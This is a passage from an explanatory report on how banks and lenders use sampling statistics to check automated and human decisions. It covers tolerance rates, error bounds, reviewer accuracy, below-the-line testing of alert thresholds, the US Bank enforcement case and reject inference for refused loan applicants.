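| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |

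The table stops at 1%, but the formula also works for lower tolerances. At 0.1%, the stricter tolerance for a bank with 50,000 closed alerts, it gives a sample size of 2,995 decisions at 95% confidence.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut that medical researchers also use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if a study of n patients finds no case of a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its frequency is about 3/n. The rule works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A lender that sells 200 loans a month to Fannie Mae can meet the 10% option by reviewing 20. If all 20 are clean, the upper 95% limit on that month's defect rate is still almost 14% under the exact formula.

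### When an exception turns up

Now suppose the bank reviews 59 closures and finds one exception. The upper bound is the value of p at which a sample of 59 would contain no more than one exception only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^59 + 59 × p × (1 − p)^58 = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no exceptions. The second is the probability of exactly one exception, which could be in any of the 59 decisions. The solution is p = 7.79%, the figure in the OCC's table of bounds. With two exceptions, the bound is 10.29%.

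The bank has not shown whether the true error rate is above or below the 5% tolerance, even though only 1.7% of the sample was wrong. A sample of 59 is the smallest that can pass the test, and it passes only if it contains no errors. Even if the true error rate is 1%, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 59 decisions will contain at least one error and fail.

A bank that expects an occasional error should plan a larger sample. If it samples 93 decisions, it can allow in advance for one error and still show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. The OCC warns examiners that the sample sizes in its table are too small when the expected error rate is above zero.

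### Why a larger population hardly needs a larger sample

Each random draw has a 5% chance of landing on a wrong decision, whether 50 out of 1,000 are wrong or 2,500 out of 50,000. The size of the population matters only because reviewers do not put a decision back after checking it, so each correct decision they remove makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be wrong. This effect is tiny unless the sample is a large part of the population.

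Exact calculation shows that population size has little effect on how many decisions a bank needs to sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong, it needs a clean sample of 51 from a population of 200, 57 from 1,000, and 59 from either 50,000 or a million. The OCC's formula leaves out population size, and the agency uses it for populations of about 100 or more.

The independence of the draws matters more. Decisions from one day may share a faulty data feed, so checking every closure from a few randomly chosen days may be convenient but less informative than drawing the same number separately. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the correction used for animals that live in herds. The required sample size is multiplied by a "design effect" of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases taken from each group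 and ρ measures how alike cases within a group are. If a bank takes 30 closures from each of ten days and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, and the 300 closures carry about as much information as 122 drawn separately.

### Why the tolerance must stay fixed after the draw

The OCC forbids examiners to change the tolerance rate or the confidence level once they have selected the items. If a bank could choose its tolerance after seeing the results, it could pass any sample. A bank that found one exception in 59 items would fail at a 5% tolerance, but it could pass by raising the tolerance to 8%, or to 11% if it found two. The bank may always report the upper bound it found, but it cannot present that bound as a tolerance it chose in advance.

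Adding cases after a bad result causes a subtler problem. Suppose the bank finds one exception in 59 cases, draws 34 more to reach 93, and declares success if those 34 are clean. The sample of 93 would have been valid if the bank had planned it from the start, but the bank had two chances to pass, first with 59 and then with 93. If the true error rate is 5%, its chance of passing is about 7.5% instead of 5%. The OCC requires a new sample when examiners want to test more items than they originally drew.

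Examiners must also record the random numbers. The handbook tells examiners who use Excel to save the numbers as a PDF immediately, because the spreadsheet generates new ones each time it opens. Without this record, an outsider could not tell whether the bank had redrawn its sample until it got a clean one.

### Proportional and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, which the OCC calls numerical sampling, every decision has the same chance of selection, so a small product may contribute no cases. Proportional sampling avoids this by drawing from each segment according to its size. The OCC's example is a bank with 12,000 loans from one channel, 5,000 from a second and 3,000 from a third. Splitting a sample of 29 in the same proportions (60/25/15) and rounding up gives 18, 8 and 5 loans.

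In that example, examiners find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. The upper bound of 20.16% applies to the three channels together. Five loans are far too few to draw a separate conclusion about the smallest channel, since two exceptions in five are compatible with an error rate of up to 81%. But the pattern is suspicious, so the examiners may draw a new sample from that channel alone.

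Risk-weighted sampling takes more cases from segments where the bank expects more errors. Suppose the 50,000 closed alerts include 5,000 that scored just below the escalation threshold. The bank reviews 300 of those and 300 of the other 45,000. It finds 24 exceptions in the first sample and three in the second.

The raw rate is 27/600, or 4.5%, but this overstates the problem because half the sample came from the risky tenth of the alerts. To correct for this, the bank divides each exception by its probability of selection. A risky closure had a 300/5,000 chance of being selected, so each risky exception counts as 16.7 alerts. Each of the others counts as 150. The estimated number of wrong closures is 24 × 16.7 + 3 × 150 ≈ 850, which is 1.7% of 50,000.

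More than half of that estimate comes from only three exceptions, so the uncertainty is large, roughly from 0.6% to 2.8% at 95% confidence. Three more exceptions among the ordinary closures would raise the estimate to 2.6%, while three more among the risky ones would raise it to only 1.8%. A bank that wants a precise overall rate therefore can't devote nearly all its reviews to the risky segment. Stevenson notes that dividing a population into segments improves precision when cases are similar within each segment and differ between segments.

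Berkovic calls it statistically meaningless to blend risk-weighted, random and targeted reviews into one headline error rate, which is true if the bank simply adds up the counts. But if the bank recorded each case's chance of selection, it can use weighting to combine the random and risk-weighted reviews. Cases picked by hand have no known chance of selection, so the bank has to leave them out of the estimate. Weighting also can't account for cases that had no chance of selection, such as transactions that never raised an alert, which need below-the-line testing.

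In *Arya Forge* (2026), two AI reviewers checked 200 records from a set of 100,000 examples for training models on finance, and 61 were marked down by at least one reviewer. The paper rightly does not present 61 out of 200 as the defect rate of the whole set, because the sample took equal numbers from groups of unequal size.

### When reviewers make mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that a reviewer marks every wrong decision as an exception and passes every right one. Real reviewers do neither. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer marks as exceptions. Specificity (Sp) is the share of right decisions that the reviewer passes. If the true error rate is p, the rate that the reviewer reports is

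observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* replaces p in the binomial formula with this expression to calculate whether a survey shows that an infection has fallen below a chosen level.

With a true error rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, a review of 10,000 decisions would look like this on average:

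| | Reviewer marks as exception | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Decision is right | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 336 | 9,664 | 10,000 |

The observed error rate is 3.36% when the true rate is 2%. The reviewers miss 60 of the 200 errors, but they also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 196 false exceptions. More than half of the reported exceptions are not errors.

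Both kinds of mistake make the simple 59-decision test less reliable. If every decision is right, a reviewer with 98% specificity will still report at least one exception about 70% of the time. The bank can deal with this by having someone else confirm each exception before counting it. The OCC similarly gives bank management a chance to respond to the examiners' facts.

Confirming exceptions does not find the errors that the reviewer passed. With 70% sensitivity and no false exceptions, each sampled decision reveals an error with probability 0.7p instead of p, so the required sample rises from 59 to 85 at a 5% tolerance and from 299 to 427 at 1%. A bank that reviewed only 59 decisions and found no errors has shown that the error rate is below about 7%, not 5%. If sensitivity is very low, a clean result gives almost no evidence that the error rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches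 that conclusion about an automated checker that recognised only about a fifth of defect patterns.

### Correcting the observed rate

A bank that knows Se and Sp can work backwards from the observed rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0336 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 0.02, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the algebra is the same for people who check alerts.

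When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. With an observed rate of 3.36%, the true error rate is 3.4% if the specificity is 99%, but 0.5% if it is 97%. At 96%, the formula gives a negative number because false exceptions alone would exceed the observed rate. The correction also becomes unstable as Se + Sp − 1 approaches zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). At zero, the reviewer does no better than marking exceptions at random.

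Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Let q be the observed rate in a sample of n decisions, and suppose the bank estimated Se from m₁ decisions known to be wrong and Sp from m₀ known to be right. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With a sample of 2,000 decisions, the rates in the table, and 100 wrong and 200 right test cases, the corrected error rate is 2%, give or take three percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 5%. Using 2,000 right test cases instead of 200 reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. Adding more wrong test cases barely helps, because p² is tiny. A bank therefore needs mostly right test cases to correct a low error rate for the reviewer's mistakes, though it still needs wrong ones to measure how many wrong decisions the reviewer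 catches.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each type, and using the result to decide how to divide the remaining test cases.

### Seeded cases and blind double review

A firm can obtain these estimates by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. A senior panel might take alerts that it agrees were rightly closed, then alter some of the files so that they should be escalated. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 altered files, the estimated sensitivity is 70%. The reviewers must not know which files are tests, or they will take more care over them.

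Reviewers may find planted errors more easily than real ones, because planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of. A single detection rate can also hide differences between types of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared six AI systems that reviewed them. Systems with similar overall detection rates caught visibly different sets of errors, and the correlation between any two systems was between 0.2 and 0.54. People checking alerts may differ in the same way. If so, the bank learns more by planting several types of error and scoring each type separately.

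The other method is blind double review. Two people check the same decisions without seeing each other's conclusions, and a panel settles every case that either of them marks as an exception. Suppose they review 2,000 decisions. The panel confirms 28 errors found by reviewer A and 30 found by reviewer B, including 21 that both found. Reviewer A caught 21 of the 30 errors that B found, so A's estimated sensitivity is 70%. B's is 21/28, or 75%. The estimated total number of errors is 28 × 30 / 21 = 40. Together the reviewers found 37, which leaves about three that neither found.

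Specificity is calculated from the panel's rejections. If the panel rejects 39 of A's exceptions and about 1,960 decisions were right, A's specificity is 1 − 39/1,960, or 98%.

This calculation assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. But some errors are hard for anyone to catch, for instance when the decisive document is missing from the file. The second reviewer then misses the same errors as the first, and the bank overestimates the share of errors each one catches. The positive correlations in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* would produce this bias. Double review also can't detect mistakes in the policy that both reviewers apply.

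Berkovic recommends a related test in which reviewers reinvestigate a set of alerts without seeing the original decision, because a reviewer who can see that the software closed an alert may tend to agree. Berkovic adds that the bank must not use these alerts to tune the system later, since the system would then perform better on them than on other alerts. Both tests need repeating, because reviewers' sensitivity can change with training, caseload and fatigue, which also affects loan officers.

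### How often reviewers agree

If two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the policy is unclear. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it is misleading when exceptions are rare. Two independent reviewers with the sensitivity and specificity in the table will agree on 95% of decisions, mostly because both pass nearly everything.

Cohen's kappa allows for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. For these two reviewers, chance agreement is 93.5% and kappa is only 0.28. In a real case from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether comments in human-written scientific peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.12. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure designed to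 be less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.81 on the same data. A bank that reports agreement should therefore also publish the underlying counts.

Published kappas for compliance staff or credit reviewers are hard to find, and Berkovic says almost nobody measures agreement between quality assurance reviewers. *AutoQA*, which describes an automated checker for customer due diligence in business banking, reports "inconsistent outcomes" from manual quality assurance, but its summary gives no figure.

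The closest measurements of reviewer agreement come from related work. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), people grading investment banking tasks against detailed criteria agreed 84.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.82. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two of the paper's authors, both trained in digital forensics, labelled 228 fraud reports and reached an average kappa of 0.68, though it was below 0.5 on two of the rarer types of manipulation. Both groups worked with explicit lists of questions. Staff who judge whether a pattern of payments is suspicious probably agree less.

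Professionals also disagree when they make looser judgments. Harvard Business Review (2016) reports that a customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a global financial firm and got very different quotes. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies at an insurance company, while claims adjusters differed by 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. An interview in McKinsey Quarterly gives an average difference of 44% between analysts at an investment firm who assessed the same data. These people were choosing amounts, so the percentages do not translate into rates of wrong approvals or closures.

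The two AI reviewers in *Arya Forge* disagreed on the numerical correctness of 40 of the 200 records. All 40 disagreements came from one ambiguity, whether a credit confidence score counts as an error if nobody has specified what the number means. A clearer rule would have settled them. But both reviewers ran on the same model, so even full agreement would not have shown that they were right.

### Root causes and look-backs

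Once the bank has confirmed its exceptions, it has to find out what caused them. The OCC tells examiners to check whether exceptions that look isolated have something in common, such as a weak internal control. Three errors that each seem immaterial may all come from the same fault.

Suppose the bank reviews 299 automated closures and confirms three exceptions. The estimate is then about 500 wrong closures among the 50,000, with an upper bound of 2.57%, or almost 1,300. Correcting the three doesn't fix the rest, but if all three involved payments with a blank country code, the bank can search its records for every closed alert with a blank code. Because software repeats a mistake under the same conditions, diagnosing one error can help the bank find hundreds of others without further sampling. If the three have nothing in common, the bank can't search this way and may need to re-investigate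 a much larger group.

Re-examining past decisions in this way is called a look-back. Under the OCC's handbook, examiners consider one when consumers could be harmed or the bank could face significant risk, and the bank is responsible for establishing how far a deficiency extends. The bank also needs a fresh sample of decisions made after it fixed the fault.

Delay in investigating a fault can make matters worse. Berkovic describes a case in which FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026. A spreadsheet had understated the value of foreign currency wires for about two years, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. Staff discovered the fault in late 2020 but did not immediately escalate it or assess its extent. The firm reviewed past transactions only after an inquiry from its industry regulator.

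A supervisor can also order one. The OCC's *Consent Order* against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, announced on 21 May (OCC, 2026), concerns a system that sorted alerts automatically. The agency found faults in the system's logic, data and methodology, and concluded that the system had closed alerts that needed further review. It also found that the internal auditor had failed to test high-risk areas effectively. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

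The bank must hire an independent consultant for the look-back, and the OCC must clear the consultant, method, scope and timetable. The order does not prescribe a sample size. The consultant determines whether the bank failed to report activity it should have reported, and whether its earlier reports need correcting. According to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*, the review can include transactions that the system closed by itself. The consultant's written report must list any recommendations the bank rejected, with the bank's reasons. Depending on the results, the OCC may extend the look-back to other subjects or periods.

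## Finding errors among cases that were never reviewed

A sample of closed alerts can show how often analysts or software closed one wrongly, but not how many suspicious transactions never raised an alert. Suppose a bank's rules flag 10,000 transactions in a quarter and leave a million unflagged, and analysts find 500 of the alerts suspicious. If 0.2% of the unflagged transactions are also suspicious, the bank has missed 2,000 and caught 500 of 2,500, a recall of 20%. If the figure is 0.01%, it has missed only 100 and its recall is 83%. The bank could not work out which figure is right even from a perfect review of the alerts, because they would be the same in both cases.

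A sample of approved loans likewise leaves out the applicants who would have repaid but whom the lender refused. An analyst can investigate an unflagged transaction, but cannot check whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

### Testing below and above the line

To test below the line, a bank temporarily loosens a rule and reviews what the looser version catches. For the smurfing rule, with its limit of seven days for forwarding a deposit, the test might go like this:

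1. The bank picks a looser setting, such as ten days, and runs the rule again on past transactions.
2. It removes the customers whom the seven-day rule had already flagged. The rest, say 4,000, forwarded their money on the eighth, ninth or tenth day.
3. It draws a random sample of the 4,000 and mixes it with ordinary alerts, so that analysts can't tell which are which.
4. The analysts investigate each case as they would any alert, and the bank reports the ones that turn out to be suspicious.
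5. The bank works out the share of suspicious cases, with an upper bound, and compares it with its tolerance rate. If the share is too high, it moves the threshold and tests beyond the new one.

Above-the-line testing checks whether a stricter rule would miss activity worth reporting. The bank looks at the alerts it would no longer get if the limit were six days, and counts how many of them led to a report. If none did in a random sample of 299, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those alerts are worth reporting, and it may decide to drop them. But if the bank relies on the analysts' original decisions, it will count every suspicious alert that an analyst wrongly closed as not worth reporting.

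Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* points to a conflict of interest in the below-the-line test. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts, which need more analysts to review them, so a bank that wants to save money has a reason to judge the sampled cases leniently. Deloitte also warns against adjusting rules one at a time, because two rules may target the same behaviour, and changing one can affect how well the other works.

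A machine learning model uses a cut-off score instead of the seven-day limit, and a bank can sample the cases that scored below it. The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to agree in advance on an acceptable likelihood that the model will miss suspicious activity, so that its designers can work to that tolerance. Some supervisors ask for threshold tests more generally. In *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* (2021), the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells firms to back-test their rules periodically and to test any proposed change on sample or historical data before adopting it.

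### Why a random sample often finds nothing

The most straightforward way to estimate what the rules miss is to draw unflagged transactions at random. Unfortunately, suspicious ones are rare. If 0.2% are suspicious, the probability that a sample of 299 contains none is

0.998^299 ≈ 0.55

So the bank has a 55% chance of finding no suspicious cases, even though there are 2,000. That chance rises to 66% if its analysts recognise only 70% of the suspicious cases they see. A clean sample is still valid evidence that the rate is below 1%, but in a million cases that only means fewer than 10,000 are suspicious.

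The bank needs to sample 1,497 transactions to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one suspicious case. Finding one would show that missed cases exist but give only a rough idea of how many. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of its true value of 0.2%, so between 0.15% and 0.25%, takes about 30,700 transactions. Vis assumes that an analyst needs at least ten minutes per transaction, so reviewing them all would take more than 5,000 hours.

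Banks therefore sample more heavily near the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged transactions closest to it include 1,000 of the 2,000 suspicious ones, a rate of 5%. A sample of 299 from this group will contain about 15 suspicious transactions. If the bank then lowers the threshold to flag the whole group, its recall rises from 20% to 60%, but it also gets 20,000 more alerts.

The other 1,000 suspicious cases are scattered among 980,000 transactions, and a further sample of 299 from these would contain none of them 74% of the time. They include cases where launderers leave the money in the account for a month or use a method that no rule describes. Being near the threshold only means that a transaction resembles the pattern the rule's author had in mind. The bank can learn of some of these other cases when staff report a customer, or when the police ask about someone whose transactions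 never raised an alert. Such cases are useful for designing new rules, but the bank can't use them to estimate the rate of missed cases because they aren't a random sample.

The bank can combine the two samples by weighting them, but its estimate for the larger group will remain poor unless most of the cases it reviews come from that group.

### The Delft and Rabobank experiments

Vis's thesis tested how a bank can find a suitable threshold with the fewest reviews. The simulated bank divides transactions into 20 levels by size or another measure, then looks for the highest threshold at which no more than 20% of the transactions below it are "interesting", meaning worth a full investigation. The tolerance can be this high because "interesting" is a far looser standard than "suspicious".

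For each threshold it tests, the bank reviews a sample and calculates a confidence interval for the share of interesting transactions. Vis compared five ways of calculating the interval, checking how often each one contained the true share and how wide it was. The textbook Wald method was unreliable when the share was close to zero. If a sample contains no interesting transactions, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the bank can be certain none exist. Vis chose the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial probabilities. Its intervals contained the true share at least 95% of the time, as intended. For a sample of 264 with no interesting transactions, it gives an upper limit of about 1.4%.

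Clopper-Pearson requires a sample of 264 for a share of 20%, a margin of error of five percentage points and 95% confidence. The approximate methods required 245 or 246. At 99% confidence, Clopper-Pearson would have required 442.

Vis then compared five strategies for choosing which threshold to test next. The step strategy starts low and moves one level at a time. Bisection starts at level 10, moves to 15 if the upper confidence limit is below 20% or to 5 if it is not, and keeps halving the remaining range. It never needs more than five tests for 20 levels, or six for 40. Two other strategies review part of a sample at four levels, then continue from the most promising one by steps or by bisection. The last, Boltzmann exploration, comes from the mathematical problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It spreads reviews over all 20 levels and favours those that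 look promising so far.

The three simulated cases concerned smurfing, unusual profits from derivatives, and payments to high-risk countries. Each had 10,000 transaction totals or trading results, and Vis ran each strategy 25 times. The median numbers of reviews were:

| Simulated case | Step | Bisection | Partial samples, then step | Partial samples, then bisection | Boltzmann exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
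| Smurfing | 698 | 973 | 726 | 990 | 1,504 |
| Derivatives | 2,376 | 1,263 | 1,518 | 1,471 | 2,228 |
| High-risk countries | 1,848 | 1,056 | 1,782 | 1,518 | 1,207 |

Bisection needed the fewest reviews in two of the cases. In the smurfing case, the right threshold was near the bottom, where the step strategy starts. Vis recommends bisection overall, also because its results varied little between runs and were usually within one level of the right answer.

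In the third case, the step strategy stopped a median of 11 levels too low. The true share of interesting transactions was 13% at every level, so every threshold was acceptable. But a sample in which 15% happen to be interesting can push the upper limit to 20%, and the step strategy has many chances to draw such a sample because it tests many levels in turn. Bisection reached the top level in four tests.

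Bisection also needed 37% as many reviews, on average, when the bank reused earlier ones. For example, a bank that moves from testing level 5 to level 6 already has reviews of transactions below level 5 and needs new ones only for transactions between the two levels.

The experiments also show the danger of sampling only near the threshold. In the smurfing case, Vis assumed that criminals keep their totals just under €10,000 and its multiples, so the share of interesting transactions rises and falls along the scale. When the bank sampled only the strip just below each threshold, the two strategies that begin with partial samples typically ended about 14 levels from the right answer, at a strip with few interesting transactions but many further down. When the bank sampled everything below the threshold, the median error was zero.

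The choice of measure can matter even more. In the high-risk countries case, the highest threshold was right under the 20% tolerance, which limits the share of missed cases among unflagged transactions. When Vis instead required the rule to catch at least 80% of all interesting transactions, the lowest threshold was right. A bank can stay within a tolerance of the first kind and still miss nearly all the interesting transactions.

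These results all come from synthetic data, because almost no labelled transaction data are public. Vis built the cases from published descriptions of laundering schemes and made strong assumptions about how criminals behave, without testing whether those assumptions were plausible. The simulated analyst also never makes a mistake. Rarer events would require a larger sample for each test. If 0.2% of transactions are suspicious, a sample of 264 contains none 59% of the time. Bisection would probably keep its advantage, since running fewer tests would then save even more work.

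### What US Bank did with its test results

US Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran below-the-line tests for years and got clear results. From 2004 it used the monitoring system SearchSpace. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Complaint* (2018), one part of the system scored customers and accounts by risk each month, and the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts, starting with the highest scores. A customer with a high score could escape an alert because enough others scored higher. The bank also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

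FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes the tests, which the bank ran from 2007. Investigators reviewed a sample of alerts just below the limits. In November 2011, the bank's anti-money-laundering staff concluded that over the previous year an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed this way had led to a suspicious activity report. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the tests regularly found that reports were due on more than 25% of the transactions, and on as many as 80%.

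With rates like these, sample size and confidence intervals hardly matter. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing a problem it was not fixing. The caps let the bank employ fewer people. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts investigators worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

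The bank also hid the caps from the OCC, its main supervisor. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them. The OCC had asked for an independent validation of SearchSpace, but the employee who managed the system did the validations.

Testing just below the caps could not have found every missed case. Under a "90-day rule", an account that had triggered an alert could not trigger another from the same set of rules for 90 days, even if the first had led to a report. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. Western Union transfers that non-customers made at the bank's branches never entered the monitoring system, so they had no score and testing below the caps could not find them. In June 2013,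 more than 57,000 customers also triggered alerts over wire transfers, but the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

When the bank later analysed six months of the activity it had missed, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about nine reports per 100 alerts, far below the 50% in the tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one report can cover several alerts and the analysis covered more than the capped rules. But one would expect a lower rate further below the threshold, so a bank shouldn't apply the rate found just below the threshold to all the activity under it.

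US Bancorp, the parent company, accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $528 million, which also settled a charge that the bank had failed to report a payday lender who laundered money through it. FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. In the facts attached to their settlement, *US Bancorp 2018 DPA* (2018), US Bancorp and prosecutors agreed that management should test alert thresholds and document why they suit the bank's risks. FinCEN later fined one of the bank's executives $450,000, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

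### Refused loan applicants

A lender has three ways to fill in the missing outcomes of applicants it refused, and each has a cost or depends on an assumption.

The most reliable method is for the lender to approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The lender from the earlier examples earns £60 on a repaid loan and loses £700 on a default. Suppose it would normally refuse 3,000 applicants, of whom 15% would default, but instead approves 150 of them at random. Each loan loses an average of 0.15 × 700 − 0.85 × 60 = £54, so the experiment costs about £8,100. The lender can then estimate the default rate with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Narrowing the margin to two points would take 1,225 loans and cost about £66,000.

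The lender can reduce the cost by approving more of the applicants it only narrowly refused. At a default rate of 10%, the average loss is £16. The lender also most needs to know about these applicants, because some groups among them may have default rates below the 7.9% at which lending breaks even. As with transactions near a threshold, the lender then learns little about those it refused by a wide margin.

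A lender that relies on random approval assumes that applicants who take up the offer resemble those who don't, and that conditions will be much the same when the results arrive a year or more later. Around 22 of the 150 borrowers would also default and be worse off than if the lender had refused them, a harm that the lender's accounts leave out. The lender should exclude applicants who plainly can't afford the loan, and affordability rules may require it to, but the results then won't cover those applicants.

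The second way is to buy repayment records from a credit bureau, which show whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid their loans. The lender doesn't have to make risky loans, but it has to pay for the data and have a legal basis for using them. However, another lender chose these people, so their default rate may differ from that of the other refused applicants. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 found a loan and 8% of them defaulted. If the other 1,800 would also have defaulted at 8%, the lender was turning away many applicants close to break-even. If they would have defaulted at 20%, the overall rate is about 15% and most of the refusals made financial sense. The bureau's records can't distinguish between these two cases. The terms of the other loan also matter, because someone who struggles with an expensive loan might have managed a cheaper one.

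The third is reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from applicants the lender approved. In a common version, approved borrowers stand in for similar people whom the lender refused. Suppose the lender approved 200 of the 1,000 applicants in one band of scores, and 20 of those 200 defaulted. Each approved borrower then counts five times, which gives 100 defaults among the 1,000. This estimate is right only if the approved and refused applicants in the band were equally risky. If an underwriter picked the best 200 after looking at their savings, which the model does not record, the true number is higher.

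Some lenders allow for this by assuming that refused applicants would default at a higher rate. If the rate is one and a half times as high, the total rises from 100 to 140, but lenders have to use their judgment to choose the multiplier. More complex models estimate approval and default jointly. They work best when something affected approval but not repayment, such as a temporary change in the cut-off, but such events are uncommon. If the lender approved nobody beyond a strict cut-off, any estimate for that group is an extrapolation.

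Reject inference is attractive because it requires little beyond an analyst's time, but the lender's own records can't confirm its central assumption. The lender can check that assumption by approving a modest number of applicants at random. If reject inference predicts 8% defaults in a group and 30 of 150 randomly approved applicants (20%) default, the lender learns that the prediction is wrong before relying on it for thousands of loans.

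### When old decisions train the next model

Monitoring models usually learn from analysts' past decisions on alerts. Deloitte proposes using these decisions to train a model that routinely suppresses alerts of the kind that never lead to an investigation. This is practical because a bank has thousands of closed alerts to learn from but few confirmed crimes. Deloitte also suggests treating the time an analyst spent on an alert as a sign of its risk. But analysts also close alerts quickly when they have too many, so at a bank as short of staff as US Bank, a model trained this way might mistake alerts that analysts had no time for for low-risk ones.

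Suppose 10,000 old alerts include 1,000 that were truly suspicious. Analysts escalated 700 of these and closed the other 300, and they also escalated 180 of the 9,000 legitimate alerts. If the mistakes were random, the damage to a model trained on these decisions is moderate. In a group of alerts where half are suspicious, only 36% are labelled suspicious, so the model underestimates the risk but can still rank this group above safer ones. The damage is much greater if the 300 missed alerts have something in common, for example if the money passed through a charity and analysts tended to accept the explanation, because the model then learns from 300 examples that such payments are harmless.

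An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this error. If the bank tests the model against other dispositions from the same analysts, the model scores well for repeating their mistakes, and a model that correctly flagged the charity payments would appear to raise false positives. To find the error, the bank needs a set of cases that better-informed reviewers have investigated from scratch.

Selection adds to the problem because transactions that never raised an alert have no disposition. Deloitte notes that a bank normally knows only of the suspicious transactions it identified itself. If the developers treat all the others as legitimate, the 2,000 missed cases in the earlier example become 2,000 wrong labels. Once the second model starts suppressing alerts, analysts stop seeing those cases too, so the data for training a third model contain even less evidence of the second's errors. Similarly,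 a lender that refuses everyone in some group gets no repayment data that could correct its view of that group. If it fills the gap with the old credit model's predictions, the new model will make mostly the same predictions.

A bank can make its next model less likely to repeat the current model's errors by recording whether a person or the software closed each alert, and by not using the software's closures as labels. It can also correct old labels when quality assurance finds a mistake, and keep sending a random share of the alerts the software would close to analysts who don't know that it would have closed them. If the software closes 50,000 alerts a year, a 2% share is 1,000 reviews, or about 170 hours at ten minutes each. These reviews measure how often the software is wrong and provide training labels that don't depend on its decisions, although the labels still contain any mistakes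 the analysts make.

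## Human review before a credit decision takes effect

Referral prevents mistakes only if the lender refers the right cases and the underwriter decides them better than the software would.

### Which cases to refer

The simplest rule is to refer applicants whose scores fall within a set band. The lender in the earlier examples earns £60 on a repaid loan, loses £700 on a default and breaks even at a default risk of 7.9%. It might refer everyone with a risk between 6% and 10%, because a little new information is most likely to change the decision for these applicants.

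Suppose the software gives a group of applicants a risk of 8%, but half of them actually have a risk of 2% and the other half 14%. The lender would earn an average of £44.80 per loan to the safer half and lose £46.40 per loan to the riskier half. The software refuses them all. An underwriter who could tell the halves apart would approve only the safer one, which makes the review worth £22.40 per applicant. A second underwriter, who sorts only 70% of applicants correctly, makes it worth £8.72. If each review takes half an hour and costs £15, the lender gains from the first underwriter's reviews and loses money on the second's. For a loan ten times as large, with gains and losses in proportion, the second underwriter's review is worth £87, so it makes sense to refer more of the large loans.

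A score band misses mistakes that produce an extreme score, such as the income of £24,000 entered as £2,400. The lender could refer everyone with a very poor score, but if only one such file in a hundred contains an error, and each corrected case earns £40, the reviews are worth an average of 40p each. A policy trigger is cheaper because it refers only cases with a particular fact, whatever their score, such as an income that doesn't match the payments into the applicant's bank account. Loan size can also be a trigger. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, reports that banks involve more people in evaluating loans above a certain size, usually about €1 million.

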